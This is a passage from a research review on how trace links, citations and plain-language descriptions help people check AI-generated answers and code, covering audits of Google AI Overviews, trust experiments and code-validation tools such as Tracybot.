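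| Paraphrase | What did the cat sit on? | It sat on the mat |
| Deduction | Is the cat able to sit? | Yes |
| Deduction with an added assumption | Did an animal sit on the mat? | Yes, because a cat is an animal |

They also include induction, in which the evidence makes a conclusion likely but not certain. If the source reported that the cat sat on the mat every evening for a week, "The cat usually sits on the mat" would be an induction.

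The differences matter more in a business report. Sarkar and colleagues asked four commercial AI systems for the quarterly revenue of a fictional company, Acme, whose report gave "total revenue" as $847.2 million. One system copied the figure and another rounded it to "over $847 million". A third wrote that "revenue" was $847.2 million, which assumes that the user meant total revenue. The report supports all three answers, but a reader who wanted one product's revenue should question the third. "Is Acme doing well?" is harder still, because the answer depends on the standard the model uses for doing well. A link to the revenue figure would not show the reader that the model had applied such a standard.

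These labels could direct readers to the statements that most need checking, since an inference takes more thought to check than a quotation, which needs a quick look at its context. The proposal doesn't yet have a final list of labels and hasn't been tested with readers. Sarkar and colleagues also see a difficulty with the category for assumptions, because almost any inference depends on something unstated. The label won't help readers if most of an answer carries it.

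Researchers have already built simpler versions. *TROVE* (2025) classifies the relation between a generated sentence and its source as quotation, compression (a paraphrase or summary), inference or "others", which includes contradiction. Wei and colleagues trained a model to attach the first three labels to its own sentences as it writes. They dropped "others" because it was rare and too vague to train on, so the model has no label for a sentence that contradicts its source, which is the problem a reader would most want to know about.

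Wei and colleagues also found that models perform well on quotation but poorly on inference. The labels are therefore least reliable for inferences, which readers have the most reason to check. A correct label could also mislead, because "quotation" would make a medical note look safer even if the doctor had later taken back the quoted words.

### When people check, and what evidence does to trust

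Labels and links help only people who look at them. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *VizCopilot*, observed that 14 users of Microsoft's workplace chatbot were less likely to check an answer when the question felt simple, and that this feeling was often wrong. *VizCopilot* adds a map of the company's files to a similar chatbot. The map groups files by topic and highlights those the chatbot retrieved for its answer, so a user who asks about marketing can see whether the chatbot missed the marketing files.

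For example, one task was to answer "Who is Liam Johnson?" The fictional company had several employees with that name, and the chatbot merged them into one person. Ten of the 14 participants noticed this type of error when they looked at the files, but there is no matching figure for the ordinary chatbot. Everyone used the ordinary chatbot first, so participants may have caught the error partly because they had already spent 15 to 20 minutes with the data.

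Trust rose with VizCopilot but fell with PaperTrail. VizCopilot's participants said they could see where the answers came from, and one felt able to tell when the system was hallucinating. Some still distrusted the AI summaries on the map and wanted the files themselves. Trust may have differed because PaperTrail points out mismatches between an answer and its sources, while VizCopilot mainly shows how the chatbot found its material. Seeing that process can make a system look careful whether or not its answer is right.

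*The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems* (Li, Appleby and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of this danger. The researchers' system, LinkQ, turns a question into a search of a *knowledge graph*, a database that stores facts as connections between things. It shows one diagram of the steps it is taking and another of the search itself. The researchers tested LinkQ with 14 data specialists, warned them that answers might be wrong, and deliberately included questions that it tended to get wrong.

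LinkQ's diagram of its search steps was its most popular feature, and the researchers think it did the most to make people trust wrong answers. Experts who looked at the diagram and found it reasonable often assumed that the result was right too. When LinkQ reported that *Gladiator* had won the Oscar for best picture in 2023, one participant knew that the film was old but wondered whether the sequel had won. Seven of the 14 participants followed links to check answers against their sources, and four accepted answers without checking them. The study did not test a version without diagrams, so the researchers' view of the diagrams' effect is based on what participants said and did.

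In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) tried to counter this by changing the order in which people see information. They first watched five students use a chatbot that answered questions about food and health, with the evidence in tables next to the answer. The researchers had planted errors, for example by swapping substances linked to more disease with those linked to less. The students tended to read the answer first and then search the tables for words that matched it. One checked "a couple of strings of information" and decided that the answer looked right.

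VArify shows a summary of the evidence before the answer, along with a diagram that connects foods, chemicals and diseases. The answer appears only after the user ticks a box confirming that they have reviewed the evidence. Of the six food scientists who tried it, one looked through the diagram before ticking the box, another found the delay confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the box. A language model writes the summary as well as the answer, so people may come to rely on the summary instead.

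The best examples of catching errors came from people who already knew the subject. One participant doubted a claim that blueberries contain curcumin, a compound found in turmeric, and opened the source. The source described an experiment in which researchers injected curcumin into blueberries. A reader who knew less about food might have seen the link to a real paper and accepted the claim.

The researchers don't claim that VArify improves checking, and they point out a limit that also applies to PaperTrail. If the software doesn't retrieve a fact and the user doesn't know it, nothing on the screen will suggest that it is missing. PaperTrail's red cards can show material in the supplied papers that an answer left out, but they can't reveal a paper that nobody added.

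## Citations in AI search answers and how people use them

Unlike PaperTrail, whose users supply the papers, an AI search engine finds its own sources on the web, writes an answer and cites pages for it. These citations are probably the most widely used trace links, since more than 2 billion people see Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers at the top of many Google results.

Some forms of citation leave the reader more searching to do than others. A *source card* beside the answer shows a page's title and website, often without indicating which sentence the page supports. A *numbered marker* ties a page to a sentence, but the reader still has to find the right passage on the page. Some links also include a *text fragment*, a few words copied from the page and added to the end of the web address, which makes the browser scroll to those words and highlight them. The reader then only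 has to compare the passage with the answer.

Some links in Google's overviews have text fragments, but users may not see the links. On a computer, Google shows up to three sources next to the overview, with a button for the rest. On a phone, it may show none until the user taps "Show more" (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, 2026). Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) that the typical overview cites eight pages and makes 12 claims, so a reader with only a list of cards may have to try several pages to check one claim. Google says that its models "identify more supporting web pages" while they generate an answer (quoted in *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO*, 2026), so some of these pages may not have influenced the text.

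### How often the cited pages support the answer

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight AI search tools for *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, March 2025). The researchers gave each tool excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 news publishers, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. A Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original article in the first three results. The AI tools often gave wrong answers when they should have given none. They also made up links and cited copies of articles on other sites. The study tested whether the tools could identify the source of a quotation, which few people use AI search for. It didn't measure how often a cited page supports an answer.

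Xu and colleagues measured that directly. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they ran 55,393 searches that were trending on Google and collected 7,583 overviews. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the overviews into 98,020 single claims and compared each claim with the full text of the pages that its overview cited. It gave each claim one of five labels:

| Label | Share | Claim in the overview | What the cited pages contain |
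|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | The same statement |
| Vague | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars should end around 10:30 p.m. | That end time, but for the 2025 ceremony |
| Ambiguous | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024 | 2023 on one page, 2024 on another |
| Incorrect | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon | The mission loops around the Moon without entering orbit |
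| Omitted | 7.0% | Coachella tickets are available on AXS | Other ticket sellers, but not AXS |

The last three labels cover 11.0% of the claims. An unsupported claim can still be true, and AXS may well sell the tickets. But 58% of the overviews contained at least one unsupported claim. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports that a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues found 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported, depending on the model, so Google's overviews fall within that range. They had a smaller share of unsupported statements than GPT-4o with web search, which had about 30% in the 2025 study.

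Some of the 11% is an artifact of the method. The researchers didn't read social media posts or videos, and many of the unsupported claims came from overviews that cited these sources. If the posts and videos supported all of those claims, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts and school closings had also changed by the time the researchers downloaded the pages.

Other features of the audit make the overviews look better than they are. A claim counted as supported if *any* page cited in the overview backed it, so a reader who opens the page linked to that sentence may find no support for it there. The researchers also checked 100 of Grok's labels by hand and agreed with 98, but only 20 of the labels they checked were "clear", the label that covers most claims. If one "clear" claim in 20 were unsupported, the overall rate of unsupported claims would rise by four percentage points,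 and a check of 20 could easily miss this.

Longer and harder questions give much worse results. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 health questions averaging 44 words in September 2026. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements they could check, with a margin of error of about 12 points. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. One overview advised a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the cited pages gave that advice.

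Health was Xu and colleagues' best category, with 95% of claims supported. Their 74 health overviews answered trending searches, which were probably simpler. Xu and colleagues also accepted claims that a reader could infer from a page, and compared each claim with all the cited pages. Agnoli and colleagues used a stricter classifier and then corrected for its strictness. The classifier doesn't explain the whole gap between the studies, because human coders judged only 67 of 100 sampled statements to be supported. The one-in-nine figure is therefore a poor guide to answers to long medical questions.

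Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews against criteria written by physicians. How well the cited pages supported an overview had almost no relation to its score for accuracy and completeness (correlation 0.01). Overviews without citations scored 40.4%, and those with citations scored 39.2%. One likely reason is that 89% of the accuracy points that overviews lost were for missing content, which readers can't detect from the links. Overviews without citations were more common for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%), though this pattern was weaker for short questions.

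A cited page can support a claim and still be a weak source. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) describes an audit in which a detector labeled about 16% of 19,154 cited pages as AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, but a reader who follows a link to one of these pages may be checking one model's text against another's.

### Whether people open the cited pages

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyzed the browsing records of 900 US adults who made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025. When a results page had an AI summary, people clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of these visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

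The 1% figure is approximate. Pew repeated each search in April and counted a click if the next page someone had visited matched one of the summary's first three links. This method misses clicks on sources further down the list and those Google had replaced by April. But if a page appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, Pew counted any click on it as a click on the summary.

People may also search differently when a quick answer is enough. Chapekis and colleagues at Pew reanalyzed the same data and still found fewer clicks on results after allowing for the wording of the search and each person's habits. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) gives better evidence of cause because it reports an experiment. In January 2026, 1,065 people installed a browser extension that hid the overviews from a randomly chosen group. On searches that triggered an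 overview, people who saw it clicked on 0.38 ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for those who didn't. The two groups rated their search experience about equally.

In a later summary of the experiment, Agarwal and Sen reported that citations inside overviews received about 8% of all clicks. If that figure refers to searches with an overview, people clicked citations roughly three times per 100 such searches, which is more than in Pew's data but still very few.

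Browsing data can't show whether people believed the answers. Someone who wanted to know when a film came out may have had no reason to open a link, and someone who clicked may have wanted to read more, not check a claim. But so few clicks do limit how many errors people can find through the links. Even if every click in Pew's data was an attempt to check the summary, people checked it in only about one visit in 100, while more than half of the overviews in Xu and colleagues' audit contained something unsupported.

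Kim and colleagues found that links helped people reject wrong answers. Their participants opened at least one link in 39% of cases, so the finding may not apply to everyday search if people open links less often there.

### What citations do to trust when nobody opens them

A citation can affect nearly everyone else only by being visible. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* with 303 people, who each asked a chatbot up to ten questions of their own. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which were shown with zero, one or five citations. For some people, the citations were the top Google results for the answer. Others got random citations taken from earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the Moon might cite a page about taxes.

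In a study by Ding and colleagues, people rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Ratings were higher with citations than without, but five citations raised them no more than one did. Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones.

These results are less certain than the statistics suggest. The main comparison treats about 3,040 ratings as independent, though each person gave about ten. If ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.3, the data are equivalent to about 820 independent ratings, and the difference between no, one and five citations falls just short of the usual threshold for significance.

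Participants checked the citations on 9.8% of the cited answers. Checking meant pointing at the citation number, which showed the web address, so it didn't require reading the page. Participants trusted the answers they checked less than those they didn't, perhaps because checking lowered their trust or because they checked answers they already doubted. When they checked a random citation, they trusted the answer about as much as people who had no citations (7.55 and 7.73), so seeing the address may be enough to remove the extra trust that an irrelevant citation creates.

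Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 US adults. Participants all saw text from Google's overviews on the same nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines. Reference links raised trust and willingness to share the answer, and broken or invented links raised both as much as valid ones. The text stayed the same, so the links must have caused the increase. Invented links may have been more effective here than Ding and colleagues' random ones because they didn't look off-topic.

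Participants who had the links clicked more and spent longer on the answers than those who saw the same AI answers without them, so the links did not simply make people careless. The experiment doesn't show that links make people accept false claims, because the researchers changed the references but not the text. Measuring how often people catch false claims would require pairing both kinds of links with correct and incorrect answers.

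Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, offer evidence from people's own questions. Visitors to a public website asked a question, saw answers from two unnamed AI search models side by side and voted for the one they preferred. The researchers analyzed about 12,000 votes with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score *s* and turns the difference into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

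To see what influenced the votes, the researchers included features of the answers when calculating the scores. In a sample of about 800 conversations, a language model labeled each citation as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. An increase of one unit in supporting citations, on the paper's normalized scale, added 0.29 to an answer's score, and the same increase in irrelevant citations added 0.27. Either increase would give an answer about a 57% chance of beating an otherwise equal one. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

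Miroyan and colleagues call this analysis purely correlational. Answers with more citations may also be longer or more thorough, and voters preferred longer answers. Many of the "irrelevant" citations were close to the topic, so voters would have had trouble spotting them without opening the pages. A vote also shows which answer someone liked, which may not be the one they believed. The result is still worrying for developers who train models on such votes, because training could reward extra citations whether or not they support anything.

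### Trusting a checkable answer without checking it

Readers who don't check every citation in an AI answer could argue that hardly anyone looks up every footnote in a book either. Ding and colleagues draw on the philosopher Annette Baier, who saw trust as partly a willingness not to monitor someone, as when a customer lets a mechanic work unwatched. On this view, being able to check the citations is a good reason to trust an answer, even if the reader never checks them.

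That holds when false claims are less likely than true ones to have a citation. In terms of odds:

odds that a cited claim is true = odds before seeing the citation × P(citation if true) / P(citation if false)

An author who invents a footnote risks their reputation, so in a good book the fraction is well above 1. If a search engine cites pages for true and false claims alike, the fraction is 1 and a citation should not change the reader's confidence in a claim. The health overviews look closer to this second case, since those with citations scored no better than those without. The comparison is rough, because the questions Google answered without citations tended to differ in kind from those it answered with them.

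Readers of a book also benefit from each other's checks, because they all have the same footnotes and one complaint can lead to a correction. An AI answer may change from one search to the next, so one user's check is less useful to others. Audits partly make up for this by estimating how often a tool's citations fail on a given type of question.

Whether to rely on such an estimate depends on the stakes. Checking is worthwhile when

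p × q × L > c

where p is the chance that the claim is false, q is the chance that opening the source reveals this, L is the cost of believing a false claim, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose that one claim in 20 is false, the source exposes half of the false ones, and a check takes a minute. Checking then pays only if a mistake would cost more than 40 minutes. By that standard it is reasonable to accept a film's release date unchecked, but not advice about a child's head injury.

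A reader can also justify trust by checking occasionally. If one claim in nine is unsupported, 20 random checks have a 90% chance of finding at least one. But at the rate in Pew's data, a reader would need to see about 2,000 AI summaries to make 20 checks.

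## Generated code linked to the request and to plain-language descriptions

Unlike an AI search answer, a program written by a model usually cites no sources to check it against. Running the program shows what it does, but not whether that is what the user wanted. Users have to check it against their request, so trace links need to connect the code to the words of the request. Many people who make software by describing it to a model, a practice called *vibe coding*, can't read code, so some interfaces add a plain-language description linked to both the request and the code.

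A request never lists every case a program must handle, so the model has to decide what to do in the rest. The code it writes for those cases can't be linked to any words in the request.

### A request with a missing case

Suppose that the owner of an online shop asks a model for "a function that returns a product's average star rating", to list the best products first. Customers give one to five stars. The model writes this Python code:

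```python
def average_rating(ratings):
    if len(ratings) == 0:
        return 0
    return sum(ratings) / len(ratings)
```

The request doesn't mention products that nobody has rated. Averaging their ratings would mean dividing by zero, which would crash the program, so the model wrote code that returns 0 for them. Every new product will therefore appear at the bottom of the list, below products with one star. The owner might be happy with that, or might prefer to list new products separately.

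Here are the request, a description and the code side by side:

| Request | Description | Code |
|---|---|---|
| "a function that returns" | There is an average_rating function, whose input is a list named ratings, whose output is a decimal | `def average_rating(ratings):` |
| (nothing) | If the length of ratings is 0, return 0 | `if len(ratings) == 0: return 0` |
| "a product's average star rating" | Return the sum of ratings divided by the length of ratings | `return sum(ratings) / len(ratings)` |

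Users need to see which lines of code have no link to their request. Such a line is often a decision that the model made for the user, and only the user knows whether it was right, whereas an unlinked claim in a medical summary may be an invention.

### Descriptions written by fixed rules

*Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system built around such links. Literate programming is Donald Knuth's 1984 idea that programmers should write programs for people to read, mixing explanation with code. In the new system, software derives the explanation from the code, mostly by fixed rules.

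The software first converts the program into a *syntax tree*, which records how its parts fit together, such as which steps belong to which condition. It then translates each part using a rule for that kind of part. A loop, for example, becomes "For each document in document_collection", followed by what the program does with each document. The software leaves formulas unchanged, since most people can read them. Yuan and colleagues studied 200 pairs of programs and English descriptions to find natural wordings, and designed the sentences so that each has only one possible structure.

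The rules cover every line of the code, so if the code returns 0 for an empty list, the description says so. The description also reproduces any mistakes in the code's logic.

Rules don't work well for functions from software libraries, because a literal translation would be as hard to read as the code. For these functions, a model writes a short verb phrase using the library's documentation, while the rules still supply the inputs, the result and any conditions. The phrase could be wrong, but Yuan and colleagues didn't test how faithful the descriptions are, reasoning that rules enforce most of the content.

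They did study how many bugs a description would reveal. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote programs for 148 hard tasks. For each bug, two experienced programmers looked at the task, the tests, the error message, the code and the description, and judged whether the description alone exposed the wrong behavior. The description did so for 156 of DeepSeek's 191 bugs and 169 of Opus's 203. For 86% to 91% of these visible bugs, the faulty line and a few lines around it were enough.

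Between 44% and 47% of the visible bugs came from gaps in the request, as in the shop example. In the others, the program skipped a step, added one, or used the wrong order, operation or value. The bugs that the descriptions did not expose were typically mistakes in using Python, such as calling the wrong library function or misunderstanding a setting. A description of the faulty code can look fine to anyone who doesn't know the library.

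These figures are best read as an upper limit on how often people catch bugs, because the programmers knew that each program had a bug and had the error message. A shop owner who reads "If the length of ratings is 0, return 0" still has to work out what that does to the list of products.

### From trace links to questions

Few users would read a full description of a long program, so the system uses trace links to choose which lines to ask about:

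1. A model splits the request into the smallest pieces that a program could carry out, keeping the original words and leaving out background. If one piece applies only under a condition, such as a message to show after an error, the model records that too.
2. Software uses the syntax tree to split the description into actions, conditions and formulas.
3. For each piece of the request, software finds the three most similar pieces of the description. A model accepts or rejects each candidate link after reading the surrounding text.
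4. A model examines the linked pairs, and the pieces left without a link, for mismatches.

The system makes the links after the code exists, so this is after-the-fact alignment. The mismatches it looks for include these:

| What the software finds | Possible problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A piece of the request without a link | A missing step | The owner asked for one decimal place, but nothing in the program rounds the result |
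| A piece of the description without a link | An extra step, or a gap in the request | The program returns 0 for unrated products |
| A linked pair that differs in detail | A wrong operation or value | The request was to combine two scores, and the program averages them |

Because the system splits up both the request and the code, it can find omissions, as PaperTrail does with its red cards. Finding them is easier in code, because a program shouldn't leave out anything the user asked for.

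The interface highlights the suspect line, opens the part of the description around it, and shows the related words from the request with a question, which might be what the function should return when a product has no ratings. The shop owner can accept a suggested change, keep the description as it is, or write a comment. If the owner writes "leave unrated products out of the ranking", a model changes the code and the software updates the description.

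After the user approves the description, automatic checks cover what the user can't easily judge. A model checks that the program uses library functions properly. A tool called CrossHair then checks *properties*, which are statements that must always be true. For a function that sorts a list, one property is that the result contains the same items as the original. CrossHair uses *bounded model checking*, which searches the possible paths through a program, up to a set limit, for an input that breaks a property.

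Suppose the description of the rating function includes the property "the result is between 1 and 5". The checker should find that an empty list violates this property, because the function returns 0. If the property is instead "the result is between 0 and 5", the same code passes. The model writes both the properties and the code and may make the same assumption in both, so the user has to validate the properties too.

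### How much of the improvement comes from the links

Yuan and colleagues tested the system with GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash on 1,140 general programming tasks and on tasks, drawn from 30 finance papers, that required the model to turn a trading strategy into code. Between 28.7% and 73.2% of programs passed all the tests as first written, depending on the model and the set of tasks. With the system, between 65.4% and 93.5% passed. They call both measures pass@1, or first-attempt correctness, but the higher figures come after rounds of questions and repairs.

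In these tests, a language model simulated the user and gave the feedback. It had both the request and a correct reference program, so it could look up the right answer to every question, though it could answer only what the system asked. A real shop owner may never have thought about unrated products, and may click "keep" to get on with the work. The rise in pass rates shows how much the questions can help when the user knows exactly what the program should do.

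To check the simulation, three people graded its answers and those of real users from 0 (irrelevant) to 2 (correct). Yuan and colleagues then calculated:

consistency = 1 − (average difference between the simulated user's grade and the real users' average) / 2

The result was 0.69, meaning the grades differed by about 0.6 points on average. Real users were about as inconsistent with one another (0.72). But the formula ignores the direction of the difference, so it can't show whether the simulated user gave better answers than real people, which would inflate the pass rates.

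An ablation, in which the researchers removed one part of the system at a time, gives an idea of what the links contribute. It used the 148 hard tasks:

| Programs that passed | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 91.9% | 66.2% |
| Without the library documentation | 85.1% | 58.8% |
| Without trace links | 72.3% | 58.8% |

Removing the links lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 29 of the 148 programs and DeepSeek's by about 11. GPT-5.4's drop is too large to be chance, but DeepSeek's is only about 1.3 standard errors if the runs are independent.

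This effect differs from the one earlier studies of links measured, because the system uses links mainly to help a model find mismatches. With the links, the model can compare short pieces of text instead of a whole request with a whole program. The ablation doesn't show that people validate code better when they can see the links. But it suggests a promising use for links, because people rarely open them and here benefit without having to.

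Users have to answer the questions. GPT-5.4 generated an average of 8.8 per general task and 86 per finance task, compared with 2.9 and 11.6 for DeepSeek. Between 55% and 66% of the questions led to a change in the code, so at least a third were false alarms. At 30 seconds each, 86 questions would take 43 minutes. That may be reasonable for a trading program of more than 300 lines, but users may well start skimming after the first 40.

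With GPT-5.4, the questions led to nearly six changes per general task, in programs of about 40 lines. The simulated user had the reference program, so some of these changes may have made the code more like the reference without fixing a bug.

Questions can't reveal a requirement that nothing in the request or the program suggests. In one task that the system failed, the user wanted to delete certain JavaScript files and record their names in a log file. The tests also required the program to use a particular Python logging tool, which the request never mentioned. In other cases, the user answered correctly but the model failed to make the repair, especially when it involved several parts of the program.

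### Eight people with four ways of checking code

The study with real users was small. Eight people, four of them professional programmers and four with little programming experience, each worked on eight tasks with GPT-5.4. They used the system for two of the tasks and each of three rivals for two more:

| Method | What the user does |
|---|---|
| Verifiable literate programming | Answers questions about highlighted lines of the description |
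| ClarifyGPT | Answers questions about the request before the model writes code |
| TiCoder | Accepts or rejects examples of what the program should do |
| PInG | Reviews and edits the comments in the code |

Yuan and colleagues plot pass rates against time but don't give the values in the text. They report that the system slowed people down on short tasks. On the finance tasks and some harder general ones, it led to more correct programs than the faster methods and took less time than methods with similar results. Participants also gave it the highest ratings for finding problems, understanding the code and confidence in using it.

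Each method had only 16 attempts, so a lead of 25 percentage points would amount to four programs and could easily be due to chance. The study also doesn't show how often users reject correct code. The researchers chose general tasks for which the model's first program had failed, so users had no working code to spoil on those tasks. In ordinary use, many first programs will be correct, and a user who misunderstands a question could cause the model to break one.

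### Why a model's summary can hide the bug

A simpler approach is to have a model describe the code in plain language. *Natural Language Outlines for Code* (Shi, Altınbüken and colleagues, 2025) proposes short outlines, in which the model divides a function into sections and sums up each in a phrase. The interface can show these phrases above the matching lines of code or on their own.

One of their examples is a function that plans a route through a set of points. According to its outline, the function calculates the distances between all the points, starts a route, keeps adding the nearest unvisited point and then returns to the start. It also calculates the route's length, which the outline doesn't mention. If the model had left out the line that adds each new stretch to the total, the length would be wrong, but the outline would still match the code.

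Shi and colleagues don't intend outlines to cover every detail, and they treat the code as the source of truth. That makes sense for programmers who want to navigate a file, and the outline in this example is about half as long as the code. But a person who can't read code has to rely on the outline alone.

For the shop's function, a model could write "Return 0 if there are no ratings" or "Handle the empty case". Both are accurate, but only the first tells the owner what the function returns, so that they can object if it's wrong. The bug study suggests that such details matter, since the programs mostly followed the request and went wrong in small ways. A model may also describe what the code seems meant to do instead of what it does. If `average_rating` divided by the wrong number, the model could still write that it calculates the average, based on the function's name.

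Professional developers rated 60% of the outlines excellent and 90% at least acceptable. In case studies on code review and malware, the raters judged 83.8% of outlines completely correct, and 26 of 30 specialists in analyzing unfamiliar software found outlines very or extremely helpful for detecting malware. These ratings don't measure how many bugs people catch, and a completely correct outline can still fail to mention a bug in the code.

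Outlines may be more useful for validation before the code exists. Shi and colleagues built a prototype in which the user edits either the code or the outline and a model updates the other. If the model rewrites the outline to match faulty code, the user will get no warning of the fault. But a user can approve an outline first and have the model write code to fit it. The outline then serves as a more detailed request, in which the shop owner could specify what happens to unrated products. Someone would still have to check that the code follows the outline.

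### Explanations next to each piece of code

Explanations that each cover a small piece of code leave less room for omissions. *Ivie* (Yan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that labels code as soon as a programming assistant suggests it. GPT-3.5 splits a line into its meaningful parts and explains each in fewer than 15 words, in labels just below the line. For longer suggestions, the tool labels each block of code in the margin and shows the labels for a line's parts when the user points at that line.

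In the paper's example, a climate scientist uses a suggested line of code to merge two tables. She learns from the labels that rows without a match will contain missing values, so she knows to check for them. An outline would probably have described the line only as merging the tables.

Thirty-two programmers, nearly all graduate students, used Ivie for one short image-editing task and a chatbot that could explain code for another. After each task, they answered 20 yes-or-no questions about the unfamiliar library function in the code. They got 90.2% right after using Ivie and 65.0% after using the chatbot. Guessing would give about 50%, so they learned fairly little from the chatbot. Four people's programs still produced an error at the end of the chatbot task, while nobody's did with Ivie.

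This shows that people understood the code better, but it doesn't show that they catch more errors, because the researchers planted none and chose tasks for which the assistant would almost always suggest the right function. The researchers had also expected people to examine the code more closely with Ivie, but eye tracking didn't show this. People looked at the generated code for 3.4 minutes with Ivie and 4.1 minutes with the chatbot, a difference that was not statistically significant.

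A model also generates the labels. Yan and colleagues judged 97% of them correct in a test of 100 explanations, though these covered only two function calls. They warn that a wrong label could lead a programmer to accept a serious bug or reject good code. Rule-based translation avoids most of this risk, but its descriptions are longer and stiffer than the labels.

### How accurately models link documentation to code

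Manuals and user guides already describe code. Alor, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of LLMs for Documentation to Code Traceability*, tested how well models can link such documentation to the code it describes. They used two open-source projects too new to have been in the training data of the models, which date from 2024 and early 2025.

The results are F1 scores, which combine precision P and recall R into one number:

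F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Project | Best language model | Best older method |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl4AI | 79.4% | 54.2% |
| Unity Catalog | 80.4% | 69.3% |

If precision and recall are both 80%, one proposed link in five is wrong and the model misses one true link in five. Many of the wrong links came from relying on names, as when a function's name resembles a feature in the manual but the function does something else. Others came from assuming that the project followed a common design, or pointed to connections that didn't exist.

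Alor and colleagues also asked the models to explain each link. Between 43% and 71% of the explanations were fully correct, and more than 97% were at least partly correct. Some documentation connects to the code through several steps, such as from a manual to a class to a function. The models nearly always got the two ends of these chains right, but their success with the exact steps in between ranged from 13% to 80%. A developer could therefore find the right function but get a wrong account of how the program reaches it.

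Current models would probably do better, and Yuan and colleagues' links are easier to make because a request is much shorter than a manual. But they don't report how accurate their links are. A missed link would probably lead to a needless question for the user. A false link could do more harm, because it can make a missing step look implemented. If the software linked "average star rating" to the line that returns 0, the owner might never get the question about unrated products.

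### The files behind an answer about code

Developers also ask models about existing code, for example what the shop displays for a product without ratings. The rating function returns 0, but the code for the product page, in another file, might replace 0 with "New". An answer based only on the rating function would then be wrong, even if it linked to a line that seems to support it.

*Answering Developer Questions with Annotated Agent-Discovered Program Traces* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2025) presents Trailblazer, an interface that shows the path an AI agent took through a codebase to reach its answer. Sarkar and colleagues find this approach interesting because the evidence for such answers is often spread across the codebase. If the path includes the rating function but not the product page, a developer who knows the project has a reason to doubt the answer, but a newcomer may not know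 that a file is missing.

A path of this kind shows what the agent read, but not whether that material affected its answer. The agent may have opened ten files and based its answer on two. To find out which ones mattered, someone would have to remove files and see whether the answer changed, as ContextCite does with sentences.

*Beyond Autocomplete* (2025) proposes CopilotLens, a tool that would show which parts of a codebase influenced a suggested change. It would identify these influences by reconstructing the agent's "thought process", so the ones it lists could be plausible guesses. Other tools, such as those in *AgentStepper* (2026) and *From Watching to Steering* (2026), let developers follow an agent's whole run.

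### Code linked to the conversation that produced it

A developer who works with an agent often settles the details in conversation, and colleagues who later read the code don't see that conversation. Several tools now link each line of code to it. Albu, Araújo Veras Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Tracybot*, compare three of them with their own:

| Tool | What a line links to | What the user sees |
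|---|---|---|
| Git AI | A whole session with the agent | A summary of the prompts |
| Cursor Blame | A whole session with the agent | A summary of the session |
| PromptTrace | One prompt | The prompt and the change it led to |
| Tracybot | The prompt that led to the change and the planning before it | All prompts and replies, plus earlier conversations about the line |

Suppose the agent had offered the shop owner a choice between returning 0 for unrated products and leaving them out, and the owner had replied "go with the first option". A colleague who followed a link to that prompt alone would not know what the first option was, and a summary of a long session might leave out the choice. Tracybot would show the options and the reply together. If unrated products never came up in the conversation, the colleague would learn that the model had made the decision alone.

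Tracybot records which conversation led to which lines while the agent works, instead of inferring it later. To do this, it saves a snapshot of the files just before and just after each of the agent's edits. The start of the planning is less certain. With Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, Tracybot includes up to five earlier prompts that changed no files. Some of those may be unrelated, and an important decision may lie further back.

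These links are loosely causal, since the conversation led to the code, but every line the agent writes gets one, including lines nobody asked for. The line that returns 0 stands out in Yuan and colleagues' system because it has no link to the request. Tracybot links it like any other line, so the colleague has to read the conversation to find out that nobody requested it.

The links can also go out of date when people edit the code. Tracybot compares the old and new versions of an edited block with BLEU, a score for how many short sequences of words two texts share. If the score is above 0.75, the block still counts as the agent's work. In its standard form, for two texts of equal length, the score is:

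BLEU = (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the new version that also occur in the old one, p₂ is the share of two-word sequences, and so on. If a developer changes one symbol in the middle of a block of 20 words and symbols, the score is (19/20 × 17/19 × 15/18 × 13/17)^(1/4) ≈ 0.86. The block stays linked to the agent's conversation, which is right if the developer only renamed something. But an edit of the same size could change "less than" to "greater than", and the block would then be linked to an explanation of code that no longer exists.

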